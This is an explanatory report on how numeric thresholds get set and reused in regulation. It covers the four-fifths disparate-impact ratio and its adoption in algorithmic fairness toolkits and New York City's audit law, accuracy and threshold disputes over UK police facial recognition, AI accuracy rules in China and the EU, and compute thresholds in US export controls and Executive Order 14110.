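The federal government is now withdrawing the Guidelines, for reasons that have little to do with statistics. A 2025 executive order had already led the Justice Department and the EEOC to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that its guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional.

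Their main argument is that an employer who fears liability for unequal results will start choosing people by race to even the results out. They cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven could either use a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better and risk a lawsuit, or throw out the results because of race. They think the law should use unequal results only to uncover likely intentional discrimination.

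In the opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel objects to what happens to an employer after a finding of adverse impact, but does not discuss the 80% ratio. It argues that a validation study is far too burdensome, counting 34 "essential" documentation requirements for one type of study, 25 for another and 19 for a third. It would instead presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are related to the job, and would hold employers liable only for arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job. If that view prevailed, officials could still calculate the ratio, but a ratio below 0.8 would have almost no consequence.

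Two of the other agencies behind the Guidelines have already acted. The Office of Personnel Management, which succeeded the Civil Service Commission, cited the opinion when it removed references to the Guidelines from the regulations on federal hiring. Its interim rule took effect on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Labor Department rescinded its copy, which applied to government contractors, in OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*, effective October 26. The department said it did this because President Trump had revoked the order those regulations were based on.

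The EEOC's copy matters most to private employers. The agency plans to rescind the interpretive part, including the four-fifths rule, through a final rule projected for November 2026 and effective in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). A separate proposal would remove the duty to keep records, but it must first go out for public comment. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

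Title VII will stay the same even if the EEOC completes the plan. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, so workers and state agencies can still sue over it, and courts are free to reject the Justice Department's reading. Judges seldom relied on the ratio, so workers would lose little evidence without it. Employers would lose more, because the EEOC would also withdraw a validation method that courts have long accepted. According to National Law Review, it is unclear whether judges will still find that method persuasive after the withdrawal.

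## The four-fifths ratio as a test of algorithms

American officials used the four-fifths ratio to decide which employers to look at more closely. Computer scientists later turned it into a definition of unfairness that software can check, and developers now apply it well beyond hiring.

### A definition and a theorem

Watkins and Chen trace the change to Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. That paper considers a data set that records each person's group, some other attributes and a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an employer hired them. By its definition, the data set has disparate impact if

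Pr(yes | minority) / Pr(yes | majority) ≤ 0.8

where each term is the share of that group with the favorable outcome. The paper is open about the definition's limits. It notes that the Supreme Court has resisted a "rigid mathematical formula", that disparate impact is not in itself illegal, and that the definition ignores statistical significance.

Feldman and colleagues wanted a way to check a company's algorithm without seeing it. If nobody can work out people's group from their other attributes, an algorithm that uses only those attributes can't treat the groups very differently. They measure how hard it is to guess people's group with the balanced error rate, which is the average of the share of the minority guessed wrong and the share of the majority guessed wrong. Guessing by coin toss gives a rate of 50%.

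Let β be the share of the minority that the algorithm selects. The theorem states that a ratio of 0.8 or less is possible if and only if someone can guess group membership with a balanced error rate of at most 1/2 − β/8.

The proof uses a crude guess, that everyone the algorithm selected belongs to the majority and everyone it rejected belongs to the minority. If the algorithm selects a share β of the minority and a share π of the majority, the guess is wrong about β of the minority and 1 − π of the majority, so the balanced error rate is (1 + β − π)/2. At a ratio of exactly 0.8, π equals 1.25β and the error is 1/2 − β/8. For example, if the algorithm selects 40% of the minority and 50% of the majority, the error is 45%. A lower ratio makes the guess more accurate for a given β. Conversely, anyone who can guess that well could hire everyone the guess labels as majority, and that hiring rule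 would have a ratio of 0.8 or less.

To certify a data set, an auditor trains a model to guess group membership as accurately as possible. If the model's error stays above 1/2 − β/8, the auditor declares the data free of disparate impact. But the guarantee covers only decisions that select at least a share β of the minority. Suppose β is 40% and the best possible guess has an error of 47%, so the data pass the 45% threshold. An employer who used the same data to select only 6% of the majority and 4% of the minority could still have a ratio of 0.67, because guessing group membership from those decisions would have an error of 49%, which is above the 47% minimum. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the bound becomes uninformative as β approaches zero.

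They also propose a way to "repair" data that fail. In their invented example, women's test scores are higher than men's on average. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are equally far up the rankings for their own sex, so the repair gives both 625. Everyone keeps their rank within their group, but the scores no longer reveal which group a person belongs to. An engineer can now change the data to remove a low ratio that would have led an official to ask the employer to explain its test.

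### Fairness toolkits

Several organizations then built the ratio into toolkits, software packages that developers use to check models for bias. Watkins and Chen examined seven of them in February 2022 and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. The documentation for Audit-AI, from the hiring-software company pymetrics, called four-fifths "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". A tutorial for IBM's AI Fairness 360 applied an equivalent threshold to data on medical spending. The toolkit Aequitas also applied the threshold to other quantities, such as the ratio between two groups' false positive rates, and gave a "pass" to any model within its accepted range.

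The exception was Microsoft's Fairlearn, which suggested no threshold and warned about the portability trap. Even so, one data scientist who found no threshold in Fairlearn took the 80% figure from IBM's toolkit instead. Watkins and Chen put total downloads at more than 600,000, but Fairlearn accounts for about 392,000 of those, and the other three packages with published counts had about 284,000 combined.

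Researchers have repeated the definition too. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) says that under the rule, a ratio below 80% shows "there is a disparate impact", but the Guidelines say only that agencies will generally regard such a ratio as evidence.

### From evidence to verdict

Watkins and Chen argue that the metric comes from the Guidelines through a series of small changes in wording, several of which are mistakes.

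| In the Guidelines | In the metric | Their objection |
|---|---|---|
| Certain agencies generally regard a low ratio as evidence | A low ratio defines disparate impact | Omits the rest of the legal analysis |
| Selection for a job | Any favorable outcome | Assumes the outcome is good for the person |
| Race, sex or ethnic group | Any division into two groups | Lumps different groups together |
| Comparison with the group that has the highest rate | Comparison with the majority | Assumes that the majority always does best |
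| The employer's applicants | The rows of a data set | The data may not represent the relevant people |

Changing the comparison group can reverse a result. Suppose an employer selects 30% of its largest group of applicants, 40% of a second group and 25% of a third. The third group passes with a ratio of 0.83 when compared with the largest group, but fails with a ratio of 0.63 when compared with the second, which the Guidelines require because it has the highest selection rate. Comparing with the largest group is an easy mistake to correct, and Watkins and Chen give a version of the formula that divides by the highest rate.

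The first change in the table does more damage, and no formula corrects it. In a legal case, someone has to choose the right population for comparison, which for firefighters in Brooklyn could be the residents of Brooklyn or of all New York City. They also have to choose a suitable statistical test and show that the employer's policy caused the gap. A toolkit does none of this, and it also skips the employer's defense and the search for alternatives. It fails a ratio of 0.75 and passes one of 0.85 without further inquiry, whereas under the Guidelines a ratio of 0.75 leads to an inquiry into whether the employer's test is related to the job.

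*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes a case that shows why the later steps matter. In 2021, when Burrows chaired the EEOC, the agency won relief for women whom a trucking company had refused to hire because of a test. Many of them had already done the work successfully, and the company had no evidence that the test was related to the job. A low ratio could have drawn attention to the test, but it couldn't have shown whether the test measured the ability to drive a truck.

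Watkins and Chen's account of the law is well supported. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) similarly finds that computer scientists model an idealized doctrine and overlook how courts have narrowed it. The practical harm is less certain. Watkins and Chen fear that companies will treat a passing ratio as proof of compliance and skip the expensive work of reducing discrimination, but they have no data on how often this happens. They also concede that it is hard to show the 2014 definition caused the toolkits to adopt the four-fifths threshold.

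### Testing a decision and designing a model

A court or agency calculates the ratio after an employer has made its decisions. Raghavan and Kim point out that developers use it beforehand, to shape the model. Developers ordinarily instruct the training software to find the most accurate model. To build in the four-fifths rule, they add the requirement that the model's ratio be at least 0.8. Hiring-software companies often do something similar by hand. They test a model, remove the data that contribute most to the gap between groups' selection rates, rebuild the model, and repeat until it passes.

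Psychologists who design hiring tests have also long checked the ratio in advance, but they weigh it against other evidence and try to understand how the test works. A developer who automates the search for a model that passes may never learn why the gap arose or which other models were available. The ratio also doesn't measure whether a model is any good, and a model that picks people at random will pass if there are enough applicants.

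Developers can also choose the test data. Raghavan and Kim note that if a model selects too few people from one group, the developer can add well-qualified members of that group to the test data. This raises the ratio without helping real applicants.

An honest developer can get a misleading ratio too. Suppose a model selects 60% of applicants with a degree and 20% of those without. If half of each group in the test data have degrees, the model selects 40% of both groups and the ratio is 1. If only a quarter of one group's real applicants have degrees, and half of the other's do, the model selects 30% of the first group and the ratio falls to 0.75. A model can therefore pass in New York and fail in Atlanta, so a developer can't certify it once for every buyer. A regulator can't easily supply standard test data either, because one model takes recorded interviews as input and another takes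 questionnaire answers.

Sometimes it isn't clear who the applicants are. Raghavan and Kim consider software that searches the profiles on a job site and recommends ten people to a recruiter. Say it recommends six men and four women. If the pool is everyone on the site, with 5,000 members of each sex, the ratio for women is 0.67. If the pool is only the 600 men and 400 women who work in the right industry, the ratio is 1. Nobody applied, so neither pool is obviously correct, and the developer can pick the one that gives a passing ratio.

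Most hiring models produce scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, so the ratio depends on where the employer sets the cut-off. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with averages of 60 and 55 and a standard deviation of 10. With a cut-off of 45, about 93% of the first group and 84% of the second pass, a ratio of 0.90. With a cut-off of 70, about 16% and 7% pass, a ratio of 0.42. An employer could report the result for the lower cut-off and then interview candidates from the highest score down. Software that writes a summary of each candidate is even harder to test this way because it has no selection rate.

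### A broader audit

Raghavan and Kim would still compare selection rates, but they would add three measures to any audit done before a model goes into use. These measures rely on information that investigators lack later. A company never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed, but the developer's training data show how past employees did.

Predictive validity is how accurate the model's predictions are. Differential validity is how much that accuracy varies between groups. A model can select two groups at the same rate and still be much worse at identifying good workers in one of them. Subgroup calibration is whether people with the same score have the same chance of the predicted outcome, whatever their group. If 60% of men and 80% of women with a certain score stay for two years, the model underrates women.

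All three measures depend on the records being fair. If managers gave one group undeservedly poor reviews, a model that reproduces those reviews will look accurate. Selection rates don't depend on the reviews, so they are still worth comparing. Raghavan and Kim also want developers to document their data and choices, and they oppose letting a successful audit protect a company from later lawsuits, since that would reward manipulation. They set no thresholds for the new measures, so an auditor would still have to judge how large a difference is acceptable.

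### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 applies the ratio to automated hiring tools. An employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The audit must compare the selection rate of each race, ethnicity and sex category with that of the most selected category, whether or not that category is the majority (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144*, 2023). Employers must post the results on their websites, including the impact ratios and the number of candidates (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, 2023). The law doesn't cover people who have not yet applied, so software that searches for potential candidates can fall outside it.

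The law sets no minimum ratio. The City of New York's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* lists calculations as its minimum requirements, and a tool with a ratio of 0.5 can meet them as well as one with a ratio of 0.95. The department describes these calculations as consistent with the section of the federal Guidelines that contains the four-fifths rule, which may lead readers to apply that threshold themselves. If the EEOC rescinds that section, employers will still have to publish their ratios, because city law requires it.

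Enforcement has been weak. The state comptroller's December 2025 audit called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city had found one. The comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says the city had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Until compliance improves, the published ratios may come disproportionately from employers with favorable results.

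### The case for keeping the ratio

The four-fifths ratio is easy to calculate, and employers, lawyers and developers already understand it. It also measures the size of a gap, unlike significance tests, which flag smaller and smaller gaps as hiring software processes more people. In the 1970s the rule often produced false alarms because samples were small, but these are less common when one program screens thousands of people.

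Another benefit, according to Raghavan and Kim, is that pressure to reduce gaps between groups' selection rates gives developers a reason to look for fairer models. Developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate but select groups at quite different rates.

### Does the threshold transfer?

When an employer uses software to accept or reject actual applicants, the ratio measures the same thing it did when a clerk graded the tests. A low ratio is still a reason to ask whether the software selects for ability to do the job. The ratio therefore transfers reasonably well as a trigger for closer review in hiring, provided that someone also checks statistical significance.

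The four-fifths ratio transfers badly as a pass mark for a model that nobody has used yet. The developer measures it on a different population from the one the model will be used on, and knows the threshold while building the model. If accuracy and equal selection rates conflict, a search for the most accurate model with a ratio of at least 0.8 will tend to end at almost exactly 0.8, so the result mostly reflects the developer's target.

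The consequences of mistakes have changed too. A false alarm under the Guidelines could force an employer to run an expensive validation study, while a developer who finds a low ratio during testing can often investigate and retrain the model for less. A missed problem can do more harm than before, because every employer that buys the software repeats it. Both changes are reasons to set the threshold closer to 1.

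The 80% figure had little justification even in its original setting, since it was a compromise between 70% and 90%. The decision to give overloaded officials a simple first test was better supported. A city agency that has to check hundreds of employers is in much the same position as those officials, but a developer with the data and a computer is not. The Guidelines don't cover lending or medicine, so anyone who wants a cut-off there has to justify it from the harms in that field.

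## Accuracy and error-rate targets

Buyers and regulators set targets for how often a system is right, such as 95% accuracy. A system can meet such a target and still be useless, because accuracy counts all errors equally, even when they do different kinds of harm, and because it depends on how often the thing the system looks for occurs.

### Accuracy, error rates and precision

Suppose the police point cameras at a busy street, and software compares each passing face with a watchlist of photographs of wanted people. In one day 60,000 people walk past, and 10 of them are on the list. The software finds 90% of the wanted people and raises a false alert for one in every 6,000 of the others. It therefore gives 9 true alerts and about 10 false ones, and it misses one wanted person. If only one of the 60,000 were on the list, the software would still give about 10 false alerts, but at most one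 true alert.

| Measure | Definition | 10 wanted people pass | 1 wanted person passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | Share of people not on the list who set off an alert | 0.017% | 0.017% |
| False-negative rate | Share of wanted people the software misses | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 8% |
| Accuracy | Share of all passers-by the software classifies correctly | 99.98% | 99.98% |

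Precision falls from 47% to 8% with the same software because the base rate, the share of passers-by who are on the list, is lower. A contract that requires 90% precision could therefore be easy to meet outside a court where many wanted people turn up but impossible in a shopping street.

Accuracy hardly changes, but it isn't very useful here. On the first day the software makes 11 errors. A system that never flagged anyone would make only 10, by missing all the wanted people, so it would be slightly more accurate. A 95% accuracy target is meaningful when the two kinds of case are about equally common, but means very little when one of them is rare.

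Police forces and their critics can disagree about live facial recognition while both quoting correct figures. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were correct, a precision of 99.5%. It also reports a false-positive rate of 0.0003%, which implies that the cameras scanned roughly three million faces to produce the ten errors. The false-positive rate matters to a passer-by who wonders how likely the police are to stop them by mistake, while an officer who has just received an alert needs the precision. Neither figure measures how many wanted people the cameras missed.

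A similar argument is taking place in Western Australia. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that a five-month police trial there scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced nine incorrect alerts and 122 arrests. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated the error rate. Nine errors are a tiny share of the faces scanned, but they look more serious when compared with the number of arrests.

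Many systems also give a confidence score for each decision. In face recognition this is a similarity score, usually between 0 and 1, and the software ignores any match that scores below a threshold. The developer chooses the scale, and the chance that a match is right also depends on the base rate, so a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that two photographs show the same person. A score can serve as a probability only if someone has checked it against outcomes, for example by confirming that 60% of the decisions scored 0.6 are correct.

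### The 5% and two-standard-deviation conventions

In statistics, 95% usually relates to the 5% cut-off for significance, not to accuracy. The British statistician Ronald Fisher, who worked at an agricultural research station, popularized this cut-off in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925). The standard deviation measures how spread out a set of measurements is. When measurements follow a bell curve, about one in 20 lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from the average. Fisher called this a convenient place to draw the line and rounded it to two standard deviations, so a researcher who followed the rule would pursue a false lead only about once in 22 trials.

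Fisher used his cut-off to decide which results deserved further work, so a false positive meant an unnecessary follow-up experiment. He wrote in 1926 that anyone who wanted stricter odds could use one in 50 or one in 100.

The 95% confidence level is the counterpart of the 5% cut-off, and describes a method of calculating ranges that contain the true value 95% of the time. If a model gets 190 of 200 test cases right, its measured accuracy is 95%, and the 95% confidence range for its true accuracy runs from roughly 91% to 97%. The two percentages are unrelated. If the model had got 120 cases right, its accuracy would be 60%, but the analyst could still calculate a 95% range. Fisher's reason for the 5% cut-off therefore doesn't justify a 95% accuracy target, even if the number sounds scientific.

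American courts took up the convention in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a Supreme Court case about grand juries in Hidalgo County, Texas. Mexican Americans made up 79% of the county's population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned over 11 years. Random selection would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of about 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. In a footnote, the Court said that with such large samples, a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

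The Court used this range because social scientists did. It didn't need to choose between two and three standard deviations, since 29 exceeds both, but the choice matters a great deal in closer cases. Chance produces a gap of more than two standard deviations about 4.6% of the time and more than three about 0.3% of the time. Later the same year, the Court cited the same range in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, a case about hiring teachers, and lower courts have often treated two standard deviations as the test.

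The convention transfers fairly well between settings as a way to decide whether a gap deserves an explanation, provided the samples are large enough. It works much less well as proof that nothing is wrong, and the British police have used it that way.

### A threshold set by testing

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, of the software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using, made by the Japanese company NEC. In the summer of 2022, the laboratory's researchers sent about 400 people through the crowds at five real police deployments. Most came from agencies that supply film extras, and the rest were police cadets. The researchers later ran the video against a watchlist of the participants' photographs and about 178,000 others from police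 records.

At its default threshold of 0.6, the software recognized 89% of the volunteers who walked past. The false-positive rate was one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 photographs and one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. Each additional photograph is another chance for an accidental resemblance, so the rate rises roughly in proportion to the size of the list. A legal limit on false positives would therefore mean little unless it also specified the size of the watchlist.

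At a threshold of 0.64 or higher, no volunteer set off a false alert, even with the full list. One did at 0.62, and seven did at 0.6. Still more did at 0.58 and 0.56, where black volunteers set off false alerts significantly more often than Asian or white ones. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.6 or higher where operationally possible.

This is a better basis for a number than the compromise behind the four-fifths rule. But the conclusion that the software treats groups fairly at 0.6 depends on the 5% convention, because Mansfield counted a system as equitable if the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Seven people are too few for that test to detect much. Black people made up about 27% of the volunteers, so even if four of the seven had been black, the result would not have been significant, because chance alone would produce four or more about one time in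 ten.

The hit rate also varied with the surroundings, from 83% to 94%, and fell when the street was crowded. All five days were bright and sunny, so the test could not measure the effect of bad weather. The false-positive rate seems to vary even more. The Metropolitan Police's figure for 2024–25, about one in 330,000, is less than a fiftieth of the test figure for a watchlist of 10,000. This may be partly because the test figure is based on seven people and the police figure leaves out mistakes that officers did not notice.

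Some users have since adopted a stricter threshold. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the laboratory now recommends 0.64 and that the Home Office, the British interior ministry, has accepted this. Government data in *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* include a three-day operation at the port of Holyhead that used 0.64 and a watchlist of 1,942. The system scanned 2,038 faces and gave no alerts. This is weak evidence for the stricter threshold, because even at 0.6, Mansfield's rates imply only about a 6% chance of any false alert in a crowd that small.

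The number does not transfer to another company's software. The laboratory later ran largely the same photographs through a program from the German company Cognitec. With NEC's program, leaving aside a pair of identical twins, no still photograph had scored above 0.653 against the wrong person, so a threshold of 0.7 would have excluded every false match. With Cognitec's program, 0.7 produced a false match in nearly a third of the searches for people who were not in the database.

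### The dispute over the police database

The Cognitec program searches the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. The police submit an image of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera, and the program returns the most similar faces. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 25,000 searches a month.

National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) contains results for five thresholds, which researchers obtained with a test database of about 180,000 photographs.

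| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all searches for people not in the database | False match, white people | False match, black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 lets the program find about seven more of every 100 people who are in the database, but it also creates a large racial gap in false matches. A person in the database who is falsely matched may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. At 0.9 there is a racial gap in how many people the program found, with 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of black people correctly matched.

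In December 2025, Wilding and Boffey revealed in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had known of the technology's bias since September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, then reversed it the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The council acknowledged in its documents that it had also greatly reduced the bias.

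The police lost many good leads only if many of the matches that disappeared were correct. On the laboratory's images, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 lost only about 8% of the correct matches. If the matches from 56 of every 100 searches had all been correct, a loss of that size would have left about 52, not 14. So either most of the lost matches showed the wrong person, or the police were using much worse images than the laboratory's, or the new threshold was well above 0.9. Poor images are a real possibility, since inspectors later found that officers had submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, as Bot Mutiny reports. The police could find out how many good leads they lost by following up a sample of the lost matches and counting how many were correct.

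The Home Office and the council have refused to disclose the current threshold. The Home Office says that at this threshold, the program finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the program reaches that rate only at thresholds of around 0.8 or below, where false matches are common for some groups.

The figures also depend on whom the police search for. With equal numbers of images from each ethnic group and sex, about 34% of searches for people not in the database returned someone at a threshold of 0.7. When the researchers reweighted the images to resemble the people police arrest, who are mostly white men, the figure fell to 13%. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test one, which raises the rate of false matches, so neither figure predicts the rate for the national system.

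The police defend the lower threshold mainly by saying that a match is only a lead. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks again, and both are supposed to look for other evidence. A low threshold makes sense if they do, because any cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and a false match then wastes some police time. Without those checks, a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. The laboratory did not test these human checks. Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that the results were intelligence rather than evidence, and POST mentions the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026 in which the technology played a part.

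Outsiders had little chance to object while this was happening. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The government has bought a replacement program and, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), promises a law and an independent body that can enforce standards. That body will have to set a new threshold for the replacement, since the old program's scores won't carry over.

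### Pass rates in China and "appropriate" accuracy in Europe

China has written numeric targets into its security requirements for generative AI, first in a technical document, TC260-003, and then in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The targets limit the share of unlawful material in training data and set pass rates for a model's answers and rates for refusing questions.

A pass rate depends heavily on the questions. Suppose a model gives an unacceptable answer to 1% of ordinary questions and to 20% of questions that testers wrote to provoke one. Its pass rate is 89.5% if half the test questions are the provoking kind, and 97.1% if a tenth are. A regulator that copied a pass rate without the question bank would keep very little of the original standard.

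Refusal rates are a form of error rate. Answering a question the model should refuse is a false negative, and refusing a harmless one is a false positive. A minimum refusal rate for questions the model should refuse needs to be paired with a maximum for harmless ones, because a model can meet the minimum by refusing everything.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lives, but it names no figure. Developers must provide instructions for use that state the system's accuracy level and the measure used to assess it. The European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards that fill in the details.

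Leaving out the number is reasonable for a law that covers both exam-grading software and medical devices, since their base rates and the consequences of their errors differ too much for a single figure to suit both. But it lets a developer choose a measure that makes its system look good. A standard could prevent some of this without a universal target if it required developers to report false-positive and false-negative rates, along with the base rate in the test data.

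*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission, considers how safety tests might help to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. Many models fail more than 10% of AI Luminate, a benchmark that measures whether they resist requests for dangerous or illegal content. Vanschoren argues that one score can't describe a model's risk, and does not turn this figure into a pass mark. The study recommends a cheap screening test of capabilities, followed by tests for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, for the models that exceed a threshold. Experts would set that threshold and revise it as models change. Vanschoren also wants safeguards against developers tuning a model to the test, which is easier when they know the questions and the pass mark.

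### Matching a human

Some rules compare the machine with a person instead of setting a percentage. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is intuitively justified because society already accepts the risk from such drivers. Unlike a fixed accuracy target, it also adjusts to the difficulty of the task.

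The choice of human baseline makes a large difference. Crash statistics describe all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. If those drivers accounted for 5% of the miles and 30% of the crashes (invented figures), the other drivers would crash at about 74% of the average rate. A self-driving car that crashes 20% less often than average would still crash more often than they do.

The comparison must also involve the same task. A car that drives only in good weather on wide roads should crash less often than people who drive everywhere. The time horizon, a measure that Vanschoren describes, is meant to address this for AI agents by rating each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. But it is usually reported as the length of task that an agent completes half the time. An agent with a one-hour time horizon therefore fails about half of one-hour tasks, so the figure does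 not mean that the agent matches a skilled person on tasks of that length.

An AI system can also match the human error rate while making different kinds of errors. A self-driving car might never fall asleep but misjudge roadworks that any person would understand. If it crashed as often as careful drivers but hit more pedestrians, many people would not call it equally safe. Human drivers' mistakes are also mostly independent, while a software fault can affect every car in a fleet on the same day.

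The method of setting targets from human performance therefore transfers, and regulators can use it for medical diagnosis or face matching if they measure how well people do the same work. For police face recognition, regulators would test operators with and without the software on the same images, and count both the suspects the operators find and the innocent people they select.

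## How thresholds on computing power were chosen

Laws that count training operations had a precedent in US export rules, which had for years restricted the sale of computers abroad according to their speed.

### Export controls on computers

American officials worried that fast computers would help other countries design nuclear weapons and break codes, so exporters needed a license to sell machines above a certain speed. Officials measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which is a rate like FLOP/s rather than a total like training compute.

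Thresholds in MTOPS soon went out of date. In September 1993 the Clinton administration raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 2,000. It relaxed the controls again in 1996, after which sales to civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China needed a license only above 7,000 MTOPS, about 36 times the old figure of 195. The government kept raising its thresholds as computers improved, and in 2006 it replaced MTOPS with a new measure.

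The 7,000 figure had more analysis behind it than the four-fifths ratio. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study the government commissioned from Stanford University, argued that a workable threshold has to lie between two bounds.

The lower bound is the speed of the computers that foreign buyers can get regardless of what the United States does. Other countries may make them, or American companies may have sold so many that officials can't keep track of them. Buyers can also build their own by clustering easily available workstations or personal computers. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts such a cluster as a high-performance computer. A threshold below this bound costs American companies sales without preventing foreign buyers from getting computers that fast.

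The upper bound is the speed that important military work requires. A higher threshold lets through the computers that officials want to restrict.

Goodman and colleagues concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control, and that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would be available worldwide by 1997. Many military applications ran at about 7,000 MTOPS, and others at 10,000 or more. In 1995, a threshold of 6,000 would have satisfied both bounds. By 1997, the lower bound would have reached the first group of applications, and officials could have protected only the second group, with a threshold between 7,000 and 10,000. If the lower bound had kept rising at the same rate, it would have passed 10,000 by about 1999. No threshold can work once the lower bound passes the speed that the most demanding applications need.

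*Building on the Basics* provided much of the basis for the policy that President Clinton announced in October 1995, according to Georgia Tech's page on the study. According to a 1998 summary by the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, the case for the new threshold was that controls below 7,000 MTOPS would become increasingly ineffective, make export controls less credible and burden the computer industry. These reasons all concern the lower bound, which analysts could estimate from what was on sale.

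The upper bound had weaker support. *Building on the Basics* reviewed what the US government used fast computers for, but another country might manage with slower ones if it could wait longer or accept rougher results. GAO's *Export Controls* found that, except for nuclear weapons, the executive branch had not identified how countries of concern might use fast computers or what speeds they would need. Other critics said the studies behind the 1996 change had flawed methods and little empirical evidence.

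A 1998 follow-up by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, set out the premises behind any such threshold: some important military work is impossible, or much worse, without fast computers; some countries of concern have the skills to do that work; and the computers have features that make them possible to control. The study then examined whether these premises still held. It was part of a regular review that Clinton had ordered in 1993, and the Commerce Department reported the study's finding that the technology was changing "at an astounding rate".

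### A threshold taken from a product

When the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022, it appears to have based its thresholds on one chip, Nvidia's A100. The rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on a scale of processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992, and it exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

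The match is too close to be an accident, although this is inferred from the figures and not from an explanation by the department. A threshold like this quickly restricts the product officials have in mind, but the manufacturer can avoid it by changing one specification. Nvidia soon offered Chinese buyers the A800, a similar chip that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second.

### 10^26 in the American executive order

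Executive Order 14110 followed a year later. It set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as genes and proteins. Developers of models above either threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) from theft, and the results of red-team tests, which try to make a model behave dangerously. Heim and Koessler point out that the order did not require companies to run these tests or protect the weights, although a company with nothing to report would have looked irresponsible.

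The order doesn't explain either number. Both were provisional, to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had issued a final rule.

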